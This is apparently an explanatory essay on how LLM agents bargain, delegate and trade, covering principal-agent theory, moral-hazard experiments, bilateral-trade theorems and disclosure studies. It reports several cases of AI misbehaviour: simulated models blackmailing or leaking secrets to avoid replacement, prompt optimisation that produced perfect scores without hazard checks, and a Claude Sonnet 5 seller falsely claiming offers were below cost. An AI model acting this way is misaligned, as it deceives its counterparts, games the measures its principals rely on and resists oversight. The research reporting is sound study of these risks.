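1. Sub-agents receive information that the orchestrator doesn't automatically share. They have their own prompts, tools and reasoning.
2. Seeing everything would be costly. A human supervisor would need too much time, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it really reached its answer. An LLM supervisor has a limited context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), tends to lose track of details in long texts, and can't interpret another model's internal calculations.
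3. Some information that matters to the result therefore stays hidden from the orchestrator, including what the sub-agents actually did.
4. The sub-agents' goals may differ from the orchestrator's. If they do, a sub-agent can gain by withholding or distorting what it knows, and the principal gets a worse outcome than it wanted.

The argument depends most on its fourth step, because hidden information does no strategic harm between agents that want the same thing. Rauba and colleagues support this step with simulated tests in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. A sub-agent reading company filings is unlikely to meet such extreme situations.

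Conflicts of interest can also arise when the model has no goals of its own. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve without its user's knowledge. A sub-agent hired from another company might under-treat to save that company computing costs.

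Rauba and colleagues address the objection that better technology could let orchestrators see everything. They reply that models store information in forms nobody can reliably read, and that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring took no resources. The second claim is too strong. An orchestrator may delegate because ten agents finish sooner than one. Checking a program against a set of tests can also take much less work than writing it, so how much conduct stays hidden depends on the task.

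Another objection is that economic models assume rational agents, and LLMs may not be rational. One reply is that training optimises LLMs for an objective, so the assumption fits them better than it fits people. The evidence from the expert markets is mixed. GPT-5.1 experts exploited nearly every chance to under-treat, but customers ignored the clearest signal available to them, and some experts sold at a loss.

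Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests more directly whether LLM agents respond to incentives when they work in a team. The test builds on a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which each member of a team bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only a share of the benefit. In Malenfant's game, an agent can answer an easy question and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost k to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. In one version, a scripted partner ensures that the team succeeds if the agent checks and fails if it doesn't. Success is worth 1 to the team, and the agent receives a share α of it. Checking is good for the team whenever 1 > 0.35 + k, but it pays the agent only if

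α > 0.35 + k

If k is 0.10, for example, the agent needs more than 45% of the benefit.

Each model made 3,015 decisions with different costs and shares. Three of them changed their behaviour close to the predicted threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when checking would have left it 0.05 worse off, and always checked when it would have left it 0.05 better off. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra checked in none of 405 cases just below the threshold and in 404 of 405 just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the threshold, but less sharply. It checked in 46% of all the decisions where checking left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of such decisions. When asked about the payoffs, both answered correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the partner.

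This generosity did not carry over to the full game, where both players were copies of the same model and had to pass on and use the warnings themselves. Fable 5 checked 56% of the time when checking was free and only 6% when it cost 0.15, and its teams never succeeded. An orchestrator therefore can't assume that a model that helps its partners in one setting will do so in another, or that a model that is good at working out payoffs will be a good teammate. Sol was accurate partly because it refused to help whenever helping wouldn't raise its own payoff.

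### Paying for results

The last objection Rauba and colleagues consider is that mechanisms designed for people may not work on AI agents. They reply that a principal can still restrict what agents can do and reward them for acting in its interest. Their example is a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. A find is worth either 2,000 or 500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one-third to two-thirds. With a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the owner expects to make 1,000 before wages. If the owner offers a bonus of 100 for the larger find, working hard raises the miner's expected pay by 33. If that is enough to make up for the extra effort, the miner works hard, and the owner expects to make 1,433 after paying the bonus.

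The bonus works because the owner sees the gold. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that when a client can observe neither an agent's ability nor its effort, payment can depend only on the value of the output. With a credence good, the client can see even that value only in part. The legal service's customer sees that its contract has caused no trouble so far, but this would be true after careful work and usually after careless work too.

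Rewarding agents for results can also produce those results without the conduct the principal wanted. Malenfant used GEPA, an automatic method, to improve the models' prompts based on their overall score. For Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate of checking for hazards fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the original game, the unsafe option was always the one that looked most attractive, and the new prompts told the agents to avoid it. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least attractive option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. An orchestrator that saw only the perfect record in the original game would have believed that its agents were checking for hazards.

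Malenfant's remedy is to train on sets of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, and to give credit for checking only when it improves the outcome in all the cases. With prompts developed this way, Muse Spark checked every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game. The remedy requires a trainer who knows which option is unsafe, so it works before deployment but not in a market where nobody knows this.

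*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) compares ways of paying agents in a simulated labour market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills, giving up the chance of income. Clients can't see skill, so they choose by price and public reputation. Under a flat fee, an agent receives its full price however well it performs, although poor work damages its reputation. Under performance pay, it receives its price multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1.

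Performance pay raised the clients' average utility from 0.31 to 0.66, and utility rose under every set of market rules that Chiu and colleagues tried. Agents also trained more on average, but this effect was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked. Better skills may therefore explain only part of the rise in utility.

When Chiu and colleagues made the previous round's winning prices public, agents undercut one another, and winning bids late in the simulation fell from 71% to 61% of the clients' budgets. Clients paid less, but agents trained less as a result, which gave clients less reason to expect better work in future. In separate runs with agents that acted at random, work became concentrated among a few agents with good reputations, because an AI agent can take on several jobs at once. Inequality was lower when the market had many types of job, each with its own reputation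 score. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64.

These results concern hidden ability more than hidden effort. Chiu and colleagues considered shirking too hard to measure, so they used the choice between training and bidding as a substitute. In the main AI-Work experiments, the quality of an agent's work on a job depends on its skill and on chance, and the agent can't choose to put in less effort. The performance pay also relies on a quality score that the simulation supplies automatically, which the buyer of a credence good wouldn't have.

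## Private valuations: why trades that would benefit both sides fail

A deal can fail even when both sides know what is for sale and can check that they got it. If a bike is worth 10 to the buyer and 6 to the seller, any price between 6 and 10 benefits both. But neither side knows the other's valuation, and each has a reason to hide its own. A buyer that admits it would pay 10 will probably pay close to 10. If it insists that it can't go above 7, it may get the bike for 7. But if the seller insists on at least 8, there is no deal, and they lose the surplus of 4 that they could have shared.

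### Splitting the difference

In 1983 the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a simple game that shows how much of the gains from trade are lost to such bluffing. An item is worth v to a buyer and c to its seller. Each value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the other, and each side knows only its own. The seller and buyer simultaneously name an ask and a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade, and they can't bid again.

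If both sides reported their true values, every worthwhile trade would go through, and the surplus would average 1/6, or 1/12 for each side. But a seller with true value c that faces an honest buyer does best to ask 2c/3 + 1/3. It makes a third fewer deals than an honest seller would but gains twice as much per deal on average, so its overall average gain rises by a third, from 1/12 to 1/9. The honest buyer's average gain falls from 1/12 to 1/27.

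Buyers who expect this will shade their bids in turn. In the standard equilibrium, both sides exaggerate:

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

Suppose the seller considers asking slightly more than this. The price is halfway between the ask and the bid, so it goes up by half the increase on every trade that still happens. In return, the seller loses the trades in which the bid was only just high enough, and each of those would have earned it the ask minus c. Bids in this equilibrium are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, so the gain and the loss balance when

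(3/4 − ask)/2 = ask − c

Solving for the ask gives the seller's formula, and the same reasoning for a slightly lower bid gives the buyer's. (A seller with a cost above 3/4 would ask less than its cost under this formula, but nobody bids that much, so it never has to sell.)

The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A seller with a cost of 0.3 asks 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 0.42, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a surplus of 0.2.

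About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way. They are the ones with the least to gain, so the loss of surplus is smaller. If d stands for the gain v − c, which has density 1 − d, the average surplus is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, = 9/64

The two sides capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible surplus of 1/6. Each gains 0.070 on average, compared with 0.083 if both were honest.

The game has other equilibria, most of them less efficient. In one, both sides treat 1/2 as the only acceptable price, and efficiency is 75%. In another, every seller asks 1 because every buyer bids 0, so nothing trades.

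### The limit on every bargaining procedure

One might expect a better procedure, such as several rounds of offers or a neutral mediator, to recover the missing 16%. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can recover all of it. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- One seller has one indivisible item and deals with one buyer.
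- Each side knows exactly what the item is worth to itself, but knows the other's valuation only as a range of possibilities with probabilities. The two valuations are independent.
- Every value within each side's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both sides care only about their average gain in money.

Under these assumptions, no procedure has an equilibrium that meets all three of these conditions: the two sides trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, neither side would ever do better on average by refusing to take part, and no outsider puts in money.

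Making honesty worthwhile is expensive. A seller will report its cost truthfully if the report helps decide whether a trade happens but doesn't affect the price the seller gets. One such rule pays the seller the buyer's reported value, v, and charges the buyer the seller's reported cost, c. Each side then gains v − c, the entire surplus, and has nothing to gain by lying. But the seller receives v while the buyer pays only c, so an outsider has to add v − c to every trade. In the uniform example this subsidy averages 1/6, equal to the average surplus from trade, and no fully efficient procedure needs a smaller one.

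Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed how to calculate the largest surplus possible without a subsidy. For the uniform example it is 9/64, which splitting the difference achieves in the standard equilibrium, so no other unsubsidized procedure would capture more than 84% of the full gains from trade.

The theorem still allows trade that is nearly efficient. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that traders need not lose more than half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If a bike is worth at least 9 to any buyer and at most 7 to any seller, the ranges don't overlap, and a fixed price of 8 always works. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* gives two further exceptions, correlated valuations and goods that can be traded in any quantity. The loss from private information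 also shrinks towards zero as more buyers and sellers join the market.

The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. Two such agents could complete every trade that benefits both sides, but each principal would be tempted to replace its agent with one that lies. Faster trading doesn't help either. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, follows the problem from trading floors to markets of AI agents and concludes that the impossibility results still hold, but the losses they imply shift elsewhere.

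### The same rule applied to different estimates

The theorem assumes that each side knows its own valuation exactly. An AI agent trading for someone else may have only an estimate, and the other agent may have a different one. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that these differing estimates can prevent a trade even if both principals want to divide the surplus the same way.

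In Xie's model, the seller's principal promises to leave the buyer a share η of the product's value to the buyer, as the seller's agent estimates it. The buyer's principal tells its own agent to insist on a share σ of the value as *that* agent estimates it. If the two estimates are mS and mB, they trade only if

(1 − η) × mS ≤ (1 − σ) × mB

If both shares are 20%, the condition reduces to mS ≤ mB. A seller's agent that puts the value at 100 asks for 80, but a buyer's agent that puts it at 90 will pay at most 72, so they don't trade.

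An example in Xie's paper shows how large the loss can be. A product is worth 1 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability, and costs nothing to supply. Each agent gets a signal of the value, which is right 78% of the time for the seller's agent and 72% of the time for the buyer's. Both principals set the buyer's share at 20%, and each agent applies the rule to its own estimate.

| Seller's signal | Buyer's signal | Seller's price | Most the buyer will pay | Trade? |
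|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2.05 | 1.95 | No |
| High | Low | 2.05 | 1.25 | No |
| Low | High | 1.15 | 1.95 | Yes |
| Low | Low | 1.15 | 1.25 | Yes |

Trade fails even when both signals are high, because the seller's agent has the more accurate signal and so estimates a higher value. The unsold products are mostly the valuable ones, and efficiency is only 36%. The result resembles Akerlof's market, although neither side is trying to take advantage of the other.

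Some of these sales would go through if the seller promised more. When both signals are high, promising 24% instead of 20% would be enough, but when only the seller's is high, the seller would have to promise 51%. If the two agents could pool their signals, they would apply the rule to the same estimate and every sale would go through.

### Which proofs help the buyer

Xie distinguishes two kinds of evidence a seller might provide, neither of which proves what the product is truly worth. *Execution evidence* proves that the promised rule produced the price, and *signal evidence* proves what the seller's agent had learned about the product's value.

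Signal evidence would let some of the failed sales in the table go through, but execution evidence would not help with any of them, because the seller did follow its rule. When a buyer's agent with a high signal sees proof that the seller's signal was also high, it raises its estimate from 2.44 to 2.80. It will then pay up to 2.24, so the sale goes through at 2.05. If the buyer's signal was low, the same proof raises the most it will pay only to 1.73, so the seller would also have to lower its price.

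The same proof can help a seller charge more. Suppose the seller has made no promise and would have charged 1.95 to a buyer whose signal was high. If the seller can prove that its own signal was also high, it can charge 2.24 for the same product. No extra sale takes place, and the buyer's average gain drops from 0.85 to 0.56.

Execution evidence matters when the buyer suspects that the seller will break its promise. In another of Xie's numerical examples, the seller can either price flexibly or commit to a price low enough for even a doubtful buyer, and the buyer can demand either 5% or 25% of the value. Without proof, the seller prices flexibly and the buyer demands 25%. Proof leads the seller to commit and the buyer to demand only 5%, which raises the seller's payoff from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. However, the buyer is almost indifferent between its two demands in both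 cases, so slightly different assumptions could eliminate this effect.

Sellers decide how much proof to supply based on their own profit. Xie shows that they will supply too little when proof mainly helps buyers make fewer mistakes and spend less on checking, and may supply too much when it mainly supports higher prices.

Sellers already gain from estimating what individual customers will pay. In a field experiment by Dubé and Misra that Xie cites, personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% over the best uniform price and cut consumers' total surplus by 23%, although more than 60% of consumers paid less. But customers can retaliate. Anderson and Simester found that people who had recently paid more for an item and then saw it deeply discounted placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. Xie models a similar reaction, in which an offer above the buyer's limit damages later trade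 even if the buyer rejects it, so a patient seller with a lasting name may price more cautiously. The model is theoretical, and Xie reports no experiment with actual pricing agents.

### How agents bargained for real people

Both field trials of agents bargaining for people come from Anthropic. In Project Deal, the market in which Rowan's agent bought the bike, more than 500 items were on offer, and the 69 agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each participant had a budget of $100, and the interviews took less than ten minutes. The results can't show how much of the possible surplus the market realised, because participants didn't say what every item on offer was worth to them.

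The trial was better suited to comparing models. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The 186 deals come from an all-Opus run, the only run whose deals participants carried out.

In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Haiku agents might otherwise have made some of these deals, so the difference doesn't prove that the market as a whole would trade more with better models. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same items for more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a sizeable difference when the median price was $12. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after competing bids. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold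 it for $35.

Participants hardly noticed a difference between the models. In a survey, they saw the results of all four runs side by side without knowing which model had acted for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results of their Opus run. That could easily be chance, since the usual standard of statistical significance would have required 20 of the 28, but a test this small could also have missed a moderate preference for Opus. Someone with a weak agent in an ordinary market has even less evidence to judge by, because they see only one outcome and can't compare results directly as these participants could.

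### Not knowing one's own principal

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and agreed swaps on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check how accurately each agent modelled its principal's taste.

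On average, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, or about 27 pairs, when guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but it is a weak basis for a trade. Suppose two agents consider swapping two books picked at random, and each judges its own principal's preference correctly 61% of the time. If both approve the swap, the chance that both readers are better off is only 37% (0.61²), and the chance that both are worse off is 15%. Bad swaps probably do less harm than one would expect from these percentages, since an agent is most likely to confuse books that its principal likes about equally.

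Although the agents traded well once they were on the floor, Anthropic found that the market fell short, mainly because agents did not know enough about their own participants. When the researchers reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. These findings are compatible because a stronger model can get a better deal by its own estimate of what its participant wants, even if that estimate is wrong.

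In the split-the-difference game, hiding valuations from the other side prevents some good trades but never causes bad ones. Bad trades can happen when an agent doesn't know its own principal's valuation. Suppose the buyer's agent knows only that the item is worth 1/2 to its principal on average. If both agents are completely honest with each other, they trade whenever the seller's cost is below 1/2. Efficiency is then 75%, lower than the 84% achieved by agents who know their principals' valuations, even though those agents bluff. In one trade out of four, the buyer values the item less than the seller did.

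The remedies differ, too. A negotiator hides its limit from the other side because revealing it would cost money, and any procedure has to counter that incentive. Making both limits public would in theory remove the obstacle, but in experiments, revealing valuations to the other side has sometimes lowered the gains from exchange. A principal usually wants its own agent to know its preferences, but explaining them takes time, and people may not know how much they want something until they see it. A longer interview would help, and so would a rule that the agent must ask before it closes a deal. Neither Rowan nor the man with two snowboards had such a rule.

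But an agent that knows more about its principal also has more to give away, such as the budget in Rowan's advertisement.

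## When more information lowers the gains from exchange

Hidden valuations prevent good trades, so more information can help agents. Free information never harms someone who decides alone, because they can ignore it. Suppose a buyer can get a bike for 9, and the bike is equally likely to be sound and worth 14 or faulty and worth 6. Without an inspection, the buyer takes it and gains 1 on average. With a free inspection, the buyer takes only a sound bike and gains 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. At a price of 5, the buyer would take the bike whatever the inspection showed, so the inspection would be worth nothing.

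Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counts one source of information as more informative than another if, in every possible decision, it allows any result that the other allows. Exact values are more informative than a ranking in this sense, because anyone who has the values can work out the ranking and disregard the rest.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel use a card-guessing game to show that more information can leave every player worse off. Two players guess the colour of a face-down card that is equally likely to be red or black. The first player names a colour aloud, and then the second does. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the opposite colour, and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true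 colour and each gets $2. Ignoring the card wouldn't help the second player, because if they kept naming the opposite colour, the first player would name the true colour and get $6 every time.

The players in the card game want different things. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, prove that more information helps every player in a class of games where the same outcome is best for all of them.

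Seeing more can also weaken a player's bargaining position. Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues point to games in which moving first is an advantage and the second player loses by seeing the first move. Suppose two agents each demand a share of $10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than $10. If the second agent sees that the first has demanded $9, its best response is to ask for $1. If the first agent knows the second can't see its demand, asking for $9 is much riskier for the first agent.

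### Insurance needs uncertainty

Public information can reduce the gains from exchange even if nobody bargains hard and everyone learns the same thing. Suppose rain will fall on one of two farms, with equal chances. The farmer who gets it will harvest 100, and the other will harvest nothing. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the harvest they end up with, so both dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to share the harvest equally, each is certain to get 50, which gives a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

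Now suppose a forecaster announces where the rain will fall before they have agreed. The lucky farmer no longer has any reason to share. Before the announcement, each farmer's expected utility is

½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5

A guaranteed harvest of 25 would give the same utility, so the announcement is as bad for each farmer as losing half of the 50. The total harvest is still 100, so efficiency measured in corn has not changed, but the farmers have lost the chance to trade away their risk. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that people in this position would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet. In this example, each farmer would pay up to 25.

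The announcement does no harm if it comes after the farmers have signed their agreement. Its effect also depends on whether anyone can act on the news, as Jiang (2023) notes in *Introduction and Traditional Models of Capital Markets* after a similar example with farmers. If the lucky farmer could use the forecast to plant more, the harvest would have to at least double, to 200, before both farmers preferred to hear the forecast first. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) presents a model in which public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but weakens the insurance they can get from one another.

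In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone owns claims to 100 units of corn now and, next year, to 200 units in a good state of the world or 80 in a bad one. A public forecast is worthless here, because identical people have nothing to trade. But someone who alone learns that the good state is coming can sell the claim to 80 units in the bad state, which will be worth nothing, and buy claims to 133 more units in the good state. That gain comes entirely from other people, so each person has a reason to spend money on forecasts that are of no use to the group.

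### Ten models in three markets

These examples prove that more information can reduce the gains from exchange among agents who reason perfectly. *Who Should Know What?* tests whether the same happens among LLM agents. The researchers placed ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three kinds of market and changed only what each agent could see about the others. In the main runs, copies of the same model played all the roles, each instructed to maximise its own gain.

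| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap two resources | Own values | Which resource the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | Own limit | Confirmation that some price would benefit both | The other's exact limit |
| Three buyers and three sellers in an auction | Own limit | Rankings of buyers by value and sellers by cost | All exact values and costs |

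The researchers scored each market twice. *Candidate quality* measures the best opportunity the agents identified, such as the best workable offer either made during a negotiation. *Realised performance* measures the outcome. Both are shares of the best possible result. If an agent proposes a swap worth 100% of the possible gains but the two settle for one worth 75%, the 25-point gap is due to bargaining rather than a failure to find the right trade.

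The table shows the share of possible gains that some of the models realised in the two markets where the terms can change the total gains.

| Market | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swaps | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swaps | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Swaps | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
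| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

### Swaps: a bigger slice of a smaller pie

In each swap market, both agents have plenty of the resource that the other prefers. Suppose agent A has three units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 5 per unit and Y at 95, and B values X at 55 and Y at 45. The study's design includes this combination. The best trade is three X for three Y, which gains A 270 and B 30, or 300 in total. But B could insist on three X for a single Y. B would then gain 120, four times as much, while A would gain only 80, and the total would fall by a third to 200.

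To find the best trade, the agents need to know only that each prefers what the other has, which the ranking shows. A few quality grades were similarly enough to recover most of the trade in Akerlof's market. Exact values help mainly with dividing the gains. From the ranking alone, B can't be sure that A would profit from giving three X for one Y, since an A that valued X at 45 and Y at 55 would lose heavily. The exact values show B that A would still gain.

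Some counteroffers raise the proposer's gain but lower the total gain. In markets where B had the better opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.63 per negotiation with coarse disclosure to 1.50 with full disclosure, and Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.63 to 1.13. For GPT-6 Sol, B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, but A's fell by 22.5%.

Hard bargaining can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers under full disclosure and still realised more of the possible gains. The share of gains each model found with rankings alone probably matters. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 found nearly all of them, so exact values could hardly improve their trades. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna missed more than a quarter. Claude Sonnet 5 proposed better trades once it could see exact values, and both sides gained, regardless of which had more opportunity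 to exploit the other.

### Bargaining: more deals, less even splits

The price of a single item only divides the surplus, so the researchers scored how evenly the agents split it. The score is 4s(1 − s), where s is the seller's share. An even split scores 1, a 75–25 split scores 0.75, a 95–5 split scores 0.19, and no deal scores 0.

With four messages per negotiation, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but its average score per deal fell from 0.84 (the score of a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (a 94–6 split). With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, while its score per deal fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

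Whether full disclosure caused a loss depends on the measure. With it, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 did much worse on the study's score, which combines agreement and balance. But they completed more of the trades that would benefit both sides, so they were more efficient by the usual definition. Full disclosure changed who got the gains without reducing them. It also improved the study's score for seven of the ten models when they had six messages.

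The agent that moved first usually won. When a negotiation allows only two messages, the first agent names a price and the second can only accept or reject it. A first mover that knows the other's limit can demand almost everything. GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first got 69% of the surplus with coarse disclosure and 97% with full disclosure, while the share of those that moved second fell from 27% to 0.4%. Knowing more did not help the second mover. When only the seller had exact information and the buyer made the single offer, sellers built on nine models gained no more than they had under coarse disclosure.

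Allowing more messages restored some balance to the deals. Under full disclosure, the average score among Claude Opus 5.5's deals rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83. GPT-5.1 instead tended to hold out. It made an offer at the last permitted moment in 17 of 30 six-message negotiations with full disclosure, compared with 5 of 30 with coarse disclosure. In 13 of the 17, it demanded more than in its previous offer.

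### Auctions: prices that rule out the trade

Full disclosure lowered the gains from exchange most in the auctions. The three buyers each submit one bid and the three sellers each submit one asking price, all at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, and the auction stops at the first pair whose bid is below the ask.

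Suppose an item costs the seller 30 and is worth 70 to the buyer. If they see only rankings, the seller might ask 40 and the buyer might bid 60, and they trade at 50. If both see the exact numbers, the seller may ask 60 because the buyer could afford it, while the buyer bids 40 because the seller could accept it. Although both know that a trade is worthwhile, they each ask for too much of the gain, so they don't trade and the surplus of 40 is lost.

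The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. For every model, the pairs formed by the submitted prices could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains under either kind of disclosure. But under full disclosure, sellers run by all ten models set prices further above their costs, and buyers run by nine of the models bid further below their values. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only model whose realised gains did not fall.

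Theory does not predict these failures for agents that know one another's limits. If the seller in the example asks 60 and the buyer bids 40, either would gain by accepting the other's price, so this is not an equilibrium. Both naming 50 is an equilibrium, because neither could then gain by changing its price. But both naming 35 or both naming 65 is also an equilibrium, and the rules don't help the agents settle on one. With full disclosure, the agents know how much there is to divide but still not how to divide it, like the two agents who demand shares of $10 without seeing each other's demands.

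The losses were concentrated where the most surplus was at stake. The researchers grouped the auctions by the surplus on the last profitable pair. When this was between 35 and 50, full disclosure reduced the number of completed trades for nine models and left Claude Sonnet 5's unchanged. When it was between 2 and 8, several models completed more trades, perhaps because they could see that holding out would gain them little. Bargaining between different models followed a similar pattern. When the surplus was small, full disclosure improved the scores of all six combinations tested, but when it was large, full disclosure lowered the scores of the three that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points.

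When auctions mixed different models, all six combinations still realised less of the gains from exchange with full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points. This included the three combinations with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Some features of the design probably enlarge these effects. A second auction round, which the study did not test, would let agents correct a greedy price, and the improvement with longer bargaining suggests that many would. In the swap markets, the prompt included instructions not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable, and to work out the other side's gain whenever agents had its exact values, so some of the extra demands there followed directly from instructions. The auction prompt contained no such advice, yet losses were larger in the auctions. All the models ran at a low reasoning setting. The confidence intervals cover differences between markets but not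 how much a model's answers would vary if it repeated the same market.

### When exact values help

The same study also has strong evidence for full disclosure. Swapping everything each side has in abundance is always best with two resources, but with ten it achieves only 43% to 72% of the possible gains, because some transfers do more harm than good and rankings can't show which. With ten resources, full disclosure led to better proposals from all ten models and better outcomes for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's outcomes were nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1's realised gains rose from 64% to 80% of the maximum. The agents could presumably still exploit one another, but finding a good trade had become the bigger problem.

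Too little information can also ruin a deal by allowing bluffing. In one negotiation with the least disclosure, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and faced a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of 26.6. The buyer offered 23.3, then 25, then 26. Each time, the seller replied that the offer was below its cost, although it had written in its private notes on the second offer that it would make a profit. They did not reach a deal. With full disclosure, the buyer would have known that the seller's claim was false.

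Exact numbers also prevented some plain mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 always knew its own limit, but in 90 bargaining negotiations at each level of disclosure, it tried to accept a loss-making price 8 times with the least disclosure, 5 times with coarse disclosure and never with full disclosure. In 11 of these 13 cases, its written reasoning had recommended rejecting the offer.

Longer conversation can partly make up for a lack of disclosure. When the researchers lengthened swap negotiations from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1's realised gains rose by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything from the start. This test used only six markets.

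Another option is to give the exact values to a mediator that isn't bargaining. In a further test with four models, a third copy of each model was told to maximise the total gain and proposed a single trade, which both agents could privately accept or reject. With full information, the mediator achieved close to the maximum gain. In the same markets, agents that negotiated directly did better with coarse information than with full information. With coarse information or the least information, direct negotiation beat the mediator, which could not ask questions.

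The mediator differed in both its goal and its information, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. The experimenters also gave the mediator the true values. In an ordinary market, the agents would have to report their own values, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem would apply. Confirming only that some price would benefit both sides raises a similar difficulty, because someone trustworthy has to know both limits.

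### More sellers to compare

Having more information can also mean seeing more of the other participants. In the second market that Karten and colleagues built, each consumer sees one, three or five firms and buys from the cheapest. The firms are LLM agents, and the consumers are 50 simple programs, about 30 of which arrive each day. Each unit costs a firm $1, and running the business costs $2 a day. A firm that runs out of cash leaves for good. There were three runs per setting, each covering 365 days.

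When firms had no special instructions and each consumer compared three of them, Gemini 3 Flash firms cut their prices below cost and 87% went bankrupt. The survivors then raised prices to an average of 3.4 times unit cost. GPT-5.4 firms did much the same, with 67% bankrupt and final prices at 3.7 times cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms settled at 1.9 times cost, and none went bankrupt.

Karten and colleagues then told some of the firms to keep their price above cost, no matter what their rivals did. When each consumer saw only one firm, giving three of the five firms this instruction was enough to keep bankruptcies at 20% or less for every model. But more than 65% of firms went bankrupt when consumers compared all five, even if every firm had the instruction.

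In their introduction, Karten and colleagues attribute this to firms seeing more of their competitors' prices, but the experiment varied how many firms each *consumer* compares. That changes how customers divide among the firms. The table shows the average number of customers per day if all five firms charge different prices and have enough stock.

| Firms each consumer compares | Cheapest | Second | Third | Fourth | Dearest |
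|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

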